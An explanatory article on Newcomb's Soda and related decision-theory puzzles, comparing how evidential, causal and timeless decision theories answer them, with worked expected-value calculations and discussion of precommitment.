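# Newcomb's Soda: a decision problem that separates timeless from evidential decision theory

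## Newcomb's Problem, the chewing-gum problem and the rival decision theories

Newcomb's Soda is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will result. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a paper from the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A subject drinks one of two sodas without knowing which, then picks chocolate or vanilla ice cream. One soda brings a million dollars and a craving for chocolate, and the other brings no money and a craving for vanilla, but the subject feels neither craving. Anyone who picks vanilla also gets a thousand dollars. Picking chocolate is evidence that the subject drank the million-dollar soda, but it cannot change which soda it was. Agents who follow evidential decision theory pick the option that is the best evidence of a good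 outcome, so they take chocolate. Agents who choose by what their acts cause take vanilla, as do those who follow timeless decision theory, the new theory Yudkowsky defends in the paper.

Newcomb's Soda combines the prizes of Newcomb's Problem, the best-known puzzle in decision theory, with the causal structure of a puzzle about chewing gum and a gene. It is hard to understand without knowing both puzzles.

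### Newcomb's Problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's Problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

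| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers argue from the predictor's record. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent has watched the predictor play a thousand games without a mistake, so everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000 and everyone who took both left with $1,000. The argument also works with an imperfect predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses one that is right 99% of the time. One-boxers then average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxers average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, one-boxers average more than two-boxers if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

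Two-boxers compare the payoffs within each column of the table. Whether box B is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. One act dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is that an agent should prefer the dominant act.

Dominance reasoning works only where the state of the world is independent of the act. The online *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, illustrates this with the theft of a coat. Whether or not the police bring a charge, the thief has a coat and the honest person has none, so stealing dominates. But the argument fails because stealing makes a charge more likely. Much of the dispute over Newcomb's Problem is about which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires. The contents of box B are causally independent of the choice,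 which has no influence on them, but they are not probabilistically independent of it, because the choice is strong evidence of what the box contains.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a further argument for taking two boxes. Suppose a friend can see into box B and has agreed to signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box. You know her advice before she gives it, so it seems perverse not to follow it. The textbook also responds to the point that one-boxers end up richer. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On this view, the one-boxers who left with a million were lucky to face a full box and gave up an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is not luck of the relevant kind, because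 the predictor considers only which option an agent will take, not how it reasons or what sort of person it is, and the option is up to the agent.

Philosophers have not settled the matter. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

### The chewing-gum problem

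In Yudkowsky's second puzzle, researchers report that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. A second team then discovers that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and publishes separate death rates for people with and without it.

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

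In each row the chewers do better. Chewing lowers a carrier's risk by ten percentage points and a non-carrier's by three, and the second team has a test-tube experiment to explain why: the saliva that chewing produces kills the bacteria behind the abscesses. Chewers as a group nevertheless die far more often, because the gene that makes people prone to abscesses also makes them want gum. Suppose that 95% of chewers carry the gene and only 5% of non-chewers do. The death rate among chewers is then 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, and among non-chewers it is 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. (Yudkowsky's headline figures do not quite fit the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can reach 90%, but nothing in the argument hangs on that.)

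Chewing gum will protect you whether or not you have the gene. Yet a friend who heard that you had started chewing it would have reason to worry, just as she would if she heard that you had taken both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

Philosophers call such cases Solomon's Problem, after a version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. In their version, King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do this tend to lose their thrones, but also that the act does not cause the revolts. Uncharismatic kings are prone to such acts, and their sneaky, ignoble bearing causes the revolts.

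The smoking lesion, perhaps the most familiar of these problems, has the same form. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky preferred the chewing-gum problem because people know that smoking causes cancer, and when asked to assume otherwise, they often return to what they already believe.

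### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories grew out of the dispute. Both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for how much the agent values that outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by

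EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

and causal decision theory (CDT) by

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*).

P(*o* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given the news that the agent does *a*. P(*o* | do(*a*)) is how likely the outcome would be if an intervention made the agent do *a* and left everything not causally downstream of the act unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a sensible person who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you hear that she took the $1, you will guess that she had a reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100 with everything else unchanged, she would be $99 poorer.

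In the gum story one can draw the "do" operation as surgery on a diagram. An arrow runs from the gene to chewing, another from the gene to abscesses, and a third from chewing to abscesses, for the protective effect. To work out do(chew), the agent fixes the act at "chew", cuts the arrow that comes into it from the gene, and lets the change travel only along the arrow leading out. The gene keeps whatever probability it had before. So the two theories combine the same death rates with different weights:

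P(die | chew) = P(gene | chew) × 0.89 + P(no gene | chew) × 0.08

P(die | do(chew)) = P(gene) × 0.89 + P(no gene) × 0.08

Suppose that half the population chews gum and that carriers are distributed as above, so that half the population has the gene. An EDT agent who knows nothing else about itself compares an 85% chance of death if it chews with 15% if it abstains, so it abstains. A CDT agent compares 48.5% if it chews with 55% if it abstains, so it chews. The CDT agent would chew whatever the share of carriers, because chewing lowers the chance of death by ten percentage points for those with the gene and by three for those without it.

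In Newcomb's Problem, the same surgery cuts the arrow from the agent's earlier state of mind, which the predictor examined, to the act. Box B then has some probability *p* of being full whatever the agent does. Taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent conditions on its own choice, so it takes only box B.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and is one of several ways to write CDT. Gibbard and Harper, building on a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would come about", and David Lewis and Brian Skyrms had their own formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions give equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Some defenders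 of EDT deny that their theory goes wrong in the chewing-gum problem. Their reply, known as the tickle defence, is that an agent who already knows its own craving learns nothing more about its genes by chewing.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal diagram but changes where the agent intervenes. A TDT agent regards its decision as the output of an abstract computation and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever the computation occurs. The predictor in Newcomb's Problem made its forecast by working out, in effect, what this computation would output, so the agent treats the forecast as varying with its choice and takes one box. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene for throat abscesses does not model anyone's reasoning, so the agent holds the gene fixed and chews the gum. For the same reason, it eats vanilla ice cream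 in Newcomb's Soda.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to timeless decision theory that gives the same answers in both problems. An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best result. The FDT formula applies "do" to that output, whereas CDT applies it to the physical act. Their analogy for the agent and predictor is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one knows what the other displays. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and hold that it links the agent's choice to a competent prediction but not to a lesion. They acknowledge a large gap in the theory, which is that nobody had worked out by 2017 how to recover the structure of subjunctive dependence, as Pearl had for causal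 structure using observation and experiment. FDT therefore takes the diagram as given.

### Nozick's question

In Yudkowsky's experience, many people want to take one box in Newcomb's Problem and also do the supposedly dangerous thing in Solomon's Problem. Nozick saw the difficulty with that pair of answers in 1969. His paper included two other examples of the kind that later writers called Solomon's Problem, and he thought the agent should clearly take the dominant act in both. He also favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's Problem, but had little confidence that he had convinced anyone. So he asked one-boxers what difference between the cases justifies following dominance in his other examples but not in Newcomb's.

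He did not think silence would settle the matter against them. Two-boxers who press the comparison must also explain why, if there is no relevant difference between the two cases, one seems clear and the other does not.

Most two-boxers have answered that there is no real difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Gibbard and Harper remarked in passing that Newcomb's paradox "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", and the smoking lesion makes it easy to see why they thought so. In both problems, a process that the agent's act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure thousand. If that is all there is to the structure, a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking. Since refraining looks foolish, causal theorists such as James Joyce have concluded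 that one-boxing is foolish too.

In 1993 Nozick suggested, as a compromise, that people weigh evidential and causal utility together. In Newcomb's Problem, the evidential advantage of taking one box is about a million dollars and the causal advantage of taking both is only a thousand, so almost any weighting favours one box. In Solomon's Problem, as writers usually tell it, the stakes are less lopsided, so the causal advantage can outweigh the evidential one. This would explain why people commonly answer the two problems differently, without assuming that the problems differ in structure.

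Yudkowsky designed Newcomb's Soda with both replies in mind. The sums of money are the same as in Newcomb's Problem, so an agent who mixes the two utilities and takes one box to get the million must, by the same arithmetic, eat chocolate. Anyone who takes one box and eats vanilla is following some other principle, or none. The hidden cause is a soda that the subject has not yet drunk when the story begins, whereas a gene is present from birth. Before drinking the soda, an agent can ask what it would want itself to choose later, and Yudkowsky looks to that question for the difference Nozick asked about.

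## The original case: two sodas and two ice creams

In Yudkowsky's full statement of the case, you are about to take part in a double-blind clinical test of two sodas. A pseudo-random algorithm assigns each soda to half of the subjects, so you have a 50% chance of getting either one. After drinking it, you enter a room with a chocolate ice cream and a vanilla ice cream, and you eat one of them. The Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces a strong desire for vanilla. You cannot detect this desire by introspection, just as you cannot report on single neurons in your cortex. You can infer it only from the ice cream you find yourself picking.

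Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the study ends, and those who drank the Vanilla Soda receive nothing for it. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream also receives $1,000, whichever soda they drank. Before you choose, you know all of this, and you know that 90% of earlier subjects who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, while 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

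| | Drank the Chocolate Soda | Drank the Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eat chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eat vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's Problem. The Chocolate Soda corresponds to the full box, eating chocolate ice cream to taking one box, and eating vanilla to taking both.

The 90% figures are the chance that a subject drank the matching soda, given the ice cream they chose. Because half the subjects drank each soda, the same figures hold in the other direction. For example, 90% of those who drank the Chocolate Soda went on to choose chocolate. Nine subjects in ten followed a desire they could not feel, even though doing so cost half of them $1,000. Yudkowsky finds this believable because people readily find reasons for an answer they already prefer.

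The desire is hidden to block the tickle defence, which requires an agent who can notice its own craving. The philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, extended it to agents with poor introspection. In this version, the agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about the hidden cause, reconsiders, and repeats this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that it may never settle. He also points out that Eells took the extended version to favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's Problem, so an EDT agent who used it to choose vanilla would probably lose the million in that problem.

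### What each ice cream is worth

Suppose that you value each dollar equally. An EDT agent uses the record of earlier subjects to work out how likely each soda is, given each choice:

Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT chooses chocolate, which has an expected payoff $799,000 higher. As in Newcomb's Problem, EDT favours the million-dollar option whenever the record is more than 50.05% accurate.

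A CDT agent holds the chance of each soda at 50%, because the choice of ice cream has no effect on what is already in its stomach:

Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

It eats vanilla. The $1,000 advantage would be the same if the chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda were 1% or 99%.

Chocolate eaters leave the study richer on average, and one-boxers cite the same kind of fact to defend their choice in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky is a one-boxer, so he needs to explain why this fact supports one-boxing but not eating chocolate. In the chewing gum problem, where people who avoid gum outlive those who chew it, he argues that the difference comes from an advantage that people without the gene have whatever they decide. The same applies to the soda. If every subject in the study ate vanilla, half of them would still have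 drunk the Chocolate Soda, and the average payment would be $501,000. If every subject ate chocolate, it would be $500,000. In Newcomb's Problem, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a population of one-boxers would average $900,000 and a population of two-boxers $101,000.

Yudkowsky generalizes the point by imagining an agent called Gloria. For each possible decision, she works out what agents receive for being the sort who make it, then she chooses the decision with the best result. He calls both taking one box and eating vanilla "Gloria's decision". TDT is his attempt at a general theory that yields the same decisions as hers.

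### How timeless decision theory reaches vanilla

In a causal diagram of the study, one arrow runs from the soda to the million dollars, another runs from the soda through the hidden desire to the choice of ice cream, and a third runs from the choice to the $1,000. A CDT agent cuts the arrow that enters the choice, while a TDT agent adds a node for the computation that outputs the choice and intervenes there.

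Yudkowsky argues for nodes of this kind with an example that involves no decision. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both transistor by transistor but have not done the sum yourself. Someone tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary causal diagram, your complete knowledge of the two machines would screen off one display from the other, so seeing one would tell you nothing more about the other. The probability that both show 669,186 would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But you expect the displays to match, so the right figure is 50%. Only the unknown result of the multiplication is left to connect them, so Yudkowsky gives it its own node, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about a calculation, which behaves in the diagram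 much as uncertainty about a physical cause would. He does not mean that numbers physically act on the calculators.

He then treats decisions in the same way. In his version of Newcomb's Problem, Andy's mind runs on hardware that other people can copy exactly. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., give the copy the choice, and fill box B only if the copy takes that box alone. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The diagram has nodes for the copy's choice, the original's choice, and the output of the computation that both carry out. Arrows run from the output to both choices, and from the copy's choice to the contents of box B.

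Suppose Andy follows TDT. If his computation outputs "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill box B, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If it outputs "both boxes", the copy takes both, box B stays empty, and Andy leaves with $1,000. So Andy takes one box. A CDT agent would intervene only on the 8 a.m. choice. It would then be imagining a world in which the same computation gives different answers in the copy and the original, which Yudkowsky regards as a contradiction the agent can see. To model a predictor who makes mistakes, he draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. At 90%, the expected payoffs are again $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

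The chewing-gum problem has no copy and no predictor. Yudkowsky asks how chewing could remain evidence of the gene once people had read the research. In a population of CDT agents, everyone would start chewing as soon as the results came out, and the correlation would vanish. He therefore supposes that people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow a different procedure and chew. In his diagram, one arrow runs from the gene to abscesses and another runs from the gene to the person's act, because the gene determines which procedure the person runs. No arrow runs from the gene to either procedure's output, because that output is a fixed fact, like the product of 678 and 987, and the gene doesn't change it.

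A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" makes the mistake that Yudkowsky finds in the CDT agent's reasoning about the boxes. She imagines that her decision procedure gives a new answer while the same procedure still gives the old one in every other carrier. If she imagines the answer changing in every carrier, they all avoid gum, their genes stay the same, and more of them get abscesses.

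Yudkowsky does not repeat these steps for the soda, which he says has the same structure as Solomon's Problem, but they carry over easily. The subject's computation has an arrow to the choice of ice cream but none to the soda, because the algorithm that handed out the sodas did not copy, simulate or predict anyone. When a TDT agent compares the outputs "chocolate" and "vanilla", the chance that it drank the Chocolate Soda is 50% under both, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000.

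The soda affects the subject's mind at the time of the choice, so a subject who knew exactly which computation it was running might be able to tell which soda it drank. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post, Yudkowsky addresses this by having the agent condition on what it knows about the starting state of its own computation before it compares outputs. This is supposed to screen off whatever outside influences shaped the decision. He compares those influences to upbringing, which helps determine who is making a decision but leaves the decision to that person. Subjects in the soda study know less about their starting state than this step would ideally require, since they cannot detect the desire. Timeless decision theory still recommends eating vanilla, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever probability the agent assigns to having drunk the Chocolate Soda.

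| | Newcomb's Problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Chocolate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Vanilla |
| TDT | One box | Vanilla |

CDT and TDT agents both eat vanilla to get the $1,000, so Newcomb's Soda distinguishes TDT from EDT but not from CDT. To tell a TDT agent apart from both, we also need to know how it answers Newcomb's Problem.

### Four friends and Nozick's mixture

Yudkowsky suspected that many people without training in decision theory would give TDT's pair of answers. He wrote that down, then tried the two problems on four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's Problem. He told them that the predictor had been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so that both the odds and the prizes matched those of the soda study. One friend took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said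 chocolate and changed after asking for a moment to reconsider. Two of the three one-boxers thought their answers were perfectly consistent, while the other felt they were somehow inconsistent but kept them.

The answers of four people are very weak evidence. All four were friends of Yudkowsky, who devised the soda case and questioned them himself, and they all heard Newcomb's Problem first. Even if only half of all one-boxers would eat vanilla, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sample is small and claims only that some untrained people give this pair of answers. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also mentions informal experiments in online chat rooms in which most respondents followed the pattern of TDT, but it gives no figures.

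Writers on Newcomb's Problem have often treated one-boxers as people who reason by EDT, which Yudkowsky calls a fallacy. All EDT agents take one box, but it does not follow that everyone who takes one box is an EDT agent. The modest claim is enough to support this point, because the three friends took one box and then turned down the option that EDT rates $799,000 higher.

Their answers also bear on Nozick's proposal of 1993 that people weigh evidential and causal utility together. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to evidential utility, with 1 − *w* going to causal utility. In Newcomb's Problem with a 90% predictor, taking one box is $799,000 better by the evidential sum and $1,000 worse by the causal one. The person therefore takes one box if

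*w* × $799,000 > (1 − *w*) × $1,000,

which holds whenever *w* is greater than 1/800. A person who gives evidential utility even 1% of the weight is a one-boxer.

The same person can answer the two problems differently when less money is at stake. If the Chocolate Soda brought $3,000 instead of a million, chocolate would be only $1,400 better by the evidential calculation, and vanilla would still be $1,000 better by the causal one. Someone would need to put a weight of about 42% on evidential utility to eat chocolate. A person with a weight of 10% would take one box in Newcomb's Problem and eat vanilla here, the pattern Nozick wanted to account for.

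Yudkowsky points out that this explanation fails once the million is restored. The advantages are $799,000 and $1,000 again, so eating chocolate and taking one box require the same weight *w* on evidential utility. Anyone whose weight exceeds 1/800 takes one box and eats chocolate, and anyone whose weight is lower takes both boxes and eats vanilla, so no value of *w* leads someone to take one box and eat vanilla.

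A defender of Nozick could let the weight on evidential utility change from one problem to the other, but would then have to explain why the soda lowers it. That is close to the question Nozick put to one-boxers in 1969. One could also say that the friends were inconsistent, as people often are when they choose between gambles. Yudkowsky's answer to this relies on what an agent would commit to before drinking.

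### The smoking lesion and Pruss's gene

Muehlhauser and crazy88 retell the soda case in their *Decision Theory FAQ* and count it against EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the same pair of answers when they introduce functional decision theory (FDT), but they use the smoking lesion instead of the soda case. In the smoking lesion, an FDT agent compares "I smoke, and have probability *p* of cancer" with "I refrain, and have the same probability *p* of cancer". Smoking is worth $1,000 to it, so it smokes. In Newcomb's Problem, it compares "I take one box, which is 99% likely to be full" with "I take both, and box B is 99% likely to be empty", so it takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent who faces both problems repeatedly to do best, on average, by taking one box and smoking.

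The lesion tests EDT less cleanly than the soda does. People with the lesion love smoking, and an agent might notice this desire in herself before she lights a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that smokes, though it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. They don't give a figure for how much more common the lesion is among smokers than among other people, so the EDT calculation needs one from outside the story. With their stakes, a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make an EDT agent refrain. The description of the soda study includes the corresponding figure, and the subject has no craving to notice.

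In *An odd decision theory*, published in August 2025, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) describes a case close to Newcomb's Soda, although he does not mention the soda. He imagines a gene that will one day cause a horrible death and that also makes people very likely to choose ice cream flavour A over flavour B. People without the gene are very likely to choose B. An EDT agent always picks B, however much better A tastes, because choosing A is strong evidence of a horrible death. Pruss calls this absurd, since the choice does not affect whether anyone has the gene. A CDT agent counts the risk of death equally against both flavours and picks the one it prefers.

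Pruss is less satisfied with CDT when the gene also affects taste. In his second case, you will try one of two unfamiliar flavours, A and B (perhaps oyster and sea urchin), only once. Everyone with the gene enjoys A and dislikes B, and everyone without it enjoys B and dislikes A, to the same degree. You have a 75% chance of carrying the gene. A CDT agent picks A, which it will probably enjoy, and an EDT agent picks B. But someone who picks A will think she is more likely to have the gene, and will be glad of her choice before she has tasted anything. Someone who picks B will also be glad, because she will think she is less likely to have it. Pruss takes this to suggest that neither choice is wrong.

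Pruss sketches a decision rule. An option is permissible if CDT would still allow it after you update your beliefs on having chosen it, and it is required if no other option is permissible. He admits that the rule sometimes permits no option. The rule agrees with CDT when the gene has no effect on taste, and it requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem with a fallible predictor. In the soda study, it requires choosing vanilla, because a subject who decides on chocolate becomes 90% confident of having drunk the Chocolate Soda, but vanilla would still pay $1,000 more.

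## The case with a commitment made before drinking

A person already has or lacks the gene for throat abscesses before she can think about chewing gum, and the gene might partly cause a resolution to avoid gum. The subject in the soda study hears the rules before she drinks, so she can resolve which ice cream to choose before either soda affects her. Her resolution is no evidence about which soda she will get, because the algorithm assigns the sodas without regard to it.

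Suppose the agent can make a precommitment before drinking, meaning a resolution that it will carry out with no chance to reconsider. (Yudkowsky imagines that people evolved this ability to stick to diets.) An EDT agent then gives each soda a 50% chance whichever flavor it commits to, just as a CDT agent does when choosing the ice cream. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the EDT agent commits to vanilla. An EDT agent that cannot commit chooses after drinking, and calculates that chocolate is worth $799,000 more than vanilla.

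An agent that is sure it would otherwise eat chocolate will pay up to $1,000 for the commitment. An agent that expects to behave like the earlier subjects, half of whom ate chocolate, values staying uncommitted at 0.5 × $900,000 + 0.5 × $101,000 = $500,500, so it will pay up to $500. A trader could exploit either agent by selling it the commitment for $400 before it drinks, then offering to cancel the commitment for another $400 afterwards. If the agent did not foresee the second offer, it accepts both, eats chocolate, and ends up $800 poorer after drinking the same soda it would have drunk anyway.

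CDT agents have the opposite problem. A CDT agent would bind itself to take one box before the predictor in Newcomb's Problem makes its forecast, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill box B. After the forecast, the agent wants to take both boxes. It has no such use for a commitment in cases like the smoking lesion because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, binding yourself not to smoke doesn't change your chance of cancer.

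| | Newcomb's Problem: in advance, then at the boxes | Newcomb's Soda: in advance, then at the ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box, one box | Vanilla, chocolate |
| CDT | One box, both boxes | Vanilla, vanilla |
| TDT | One box, one box | Vanilla, vanilla |

Yudkowsky's three one-boxing friends gave TDT's answers, so in both problems they chose what they would have wanted to commit to. He takes this as suggestive evidence that their answers come from one coherent principle.

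### Whether the timing makes a difference

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers one act when deciding in advance and another when the moment comes, though nothing relevant has changed. Wanting to bind yourself does not prove that you are inconsistent. A negotiator may want to make a threat irrevocable because the other side will see it and back down, even though her own preferences never change. Causal theorists can make the same argument about Newcomb's Problem, because resolving to take one box puts a million dollars in box B only if the agent does so before the prediction is made.

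Yudkowsky therefore proposes testing whether a problem is time-invariant, meaning that an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when it decided on that act. In such a problem nobody gains by deciding early, so an agent that would pay to do so is flawed. He holds that Newcomb's Problem is time-invariant because the predictor foresees last-minute decisions as reliably as earlier ones. He argues that the soda study is too, because a subject who drank the Chocolate Soda and eats vanilla receives $1,001,000 whether she decided on vanilla a week ago or a second ago.

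An EDT agent may object that the two decisions differ because deciding on vanilla is bad news about the soda only if the agent decides after drinking. Yudkowsky replies that the outcome is the same either way, and that the purpose of a decision is its outcome. He argues that, by the same reasoning, a difference in causal relations should not excuse the CDT agent that changes its mind about the boxes.

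The two excuses are less alike than this suggests. With the 90% figures, and a predictor who reads resolutions and late decisions equally well, people who decide at different times receive these average amounts:

| | Decided in advance | Decided on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Chocolate | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Vanilla | $501,000 | $101,000 |

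By this standard Newcomb's Problem is time-invariant and the soda study is not. People who committed to vanilla end up almost five times as rich as people who picked it on the spot, so the EDT agent can cite money as well as good news. Yudkowsky could answer that the late vanilla-eaters are poor only because most of them drank the Vanilla Soda, and that we should ask what would have happened to a particular subject, with her soda unchanged, if she had decided at another time. By that standard the soda study is time-invariant. But a causal theorist will ask the same question about a particular person facing an empty box B. A last-second change of mind would not fill the box, though a resolution made before the forecast probably would have.

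So EDT and CDT each have a standard by which only the other is inconsistent. To show that both are inconsistent, Yudkowsky has to let the prediction vary with a late decision while holding the soda fixed. TDT treats the two problems this way, but neither an EDT agent nor a CDT agent has to accept that treatment.

Yudkowsky admits that the test rests on an assumption, and he defends it with the broader notion of reflective inconsistency. A decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. He imagines Elan, an EDT agent able to rewrite itself, looking ahead to a problem like the soda study. Elan cares only about what its future self will receive, not about what that self's choice of ice cream will indicate. Selves that eat vanilla average $1,000 more, so Elan rewrites itself to eat vanilla. This argument needs no neutral way to compare early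 and late decisions, because Elan uses its own EDT calculation to reject the choice it would otherwise make later. A CDT agent expecting Newcomb's Problem will likewise rewrite itself to take one box, so the parallel between the theories does hold in this case.

Chocolate-eaters can expect to disagree with themselves again after the study. When a subject learns which soda she drank, she will wish she had eaten vanilla and collected another $1,000, whichever soda it was. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has used such foreseeable regret as an argument against EDT. The blog post *Desire Reflection* answers him with a lottery example. A $1 ticket gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000, and without it she has almost no chance. If she later forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won, she will hope she saved the dollar, whatever the result. She was still right to buy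 the ticket. Foreseeable regret therefore does not by itself show that eating chocolate is a mistake, though Mary's ticket raised her chance of winning, while the choice of ice cream has no effect on the subject's.

### Whether vanilla is Gloria's decision

Reflective inconsistency is not always a fault either. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes solely by alphabetical order. Any sensible agent able to rewrite itself would do so, but this hardly counts against the way it reasoned before. He excludes such cases by restricting the test to decision-determined problems. In these, an agent's outcome may depend on random numbers and on what she decides in choices she actually faces, but on no other fact about her. Newcomb's Problem qualifies, since the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. In any problem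 of this kind, no agent can do better on average than Gloria, who picks the decision whose makers do best.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, argues that such problems are not especially fair. In his variant, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the original problem. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky's definition excludes this case if the agent never faces the original problem, but Schwarz sees no reason to call one demon fairer than the other. Schwarz's objection is weaker against the soda study, where nobody rewards or punishes a disposition.

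The chewing-gum problem is not decision-determined, because the death rates depend on a gene as well as on chewing. Yet Yudkowsky says that the soda study has the same structure and still gives vanilla as Gloria's decision. The timing partly reconciles these claims. Before anyone drinks, the soda is just a random number that the payment procedure has yet to draw, and no subject has an advantage over another. After drinking, half of the subjects have an advantage, like people without the gene in the chewing-gum problem.

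A harder difficulty is that the soda affects the choice. The definition treats an agent's decision as a settled fact about her, but most subjects would eat chocolate after one soda and vanilla after the other. One can repair this by listing the possible responses to the pair of sodas:

| Response | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Vanilla after either soda | $501,000 |
| The flavour that matches the soda | $500,500 |
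| The flavour that does not match | $500,500 |
| Chocolate after either soda | $500,000 |

Vanilla still ranks first, but the repair assumes that Gloria reasons the same way after the drink. If a soda could change how people make decisions, she might reason differently by the time she reached the ice cream. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises this possibility for the smoking lesion, which might act through a person's decision theory. It also replies that a realistic lesion would promote smoking just as much among people who did not know that smoking was evidence of the lesion, so it must work some other way. Similarly, a taste for chocolate that is equally strong in people who have never heard of the million dollars would not change Gloria's calculation.

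### If every subject had committed

In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer pallas denies that EDT is dynamically inconsistent here. The argument depends on whether other people can also commit. If only you can, the 90% record describes people who chose under a soda's influence and does not apply to you. EDT then favours committing to vanilla, but pallas considers this a new game rather than an earlier stage of the original.

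Suppose that every subject commits before drinking and the 90% record still holds. Of a million subjects who commit to vanilla, about 900,000 will then drink the Vanilla Soda. An EDT agent in this population commits to chocolate beforehand and eats it afterwards, so it never changes its mind. In mixed cases, where you don't know how many earlier subjects committed, the record is weaker evidence the more likely it is that you are the only subject who committed.

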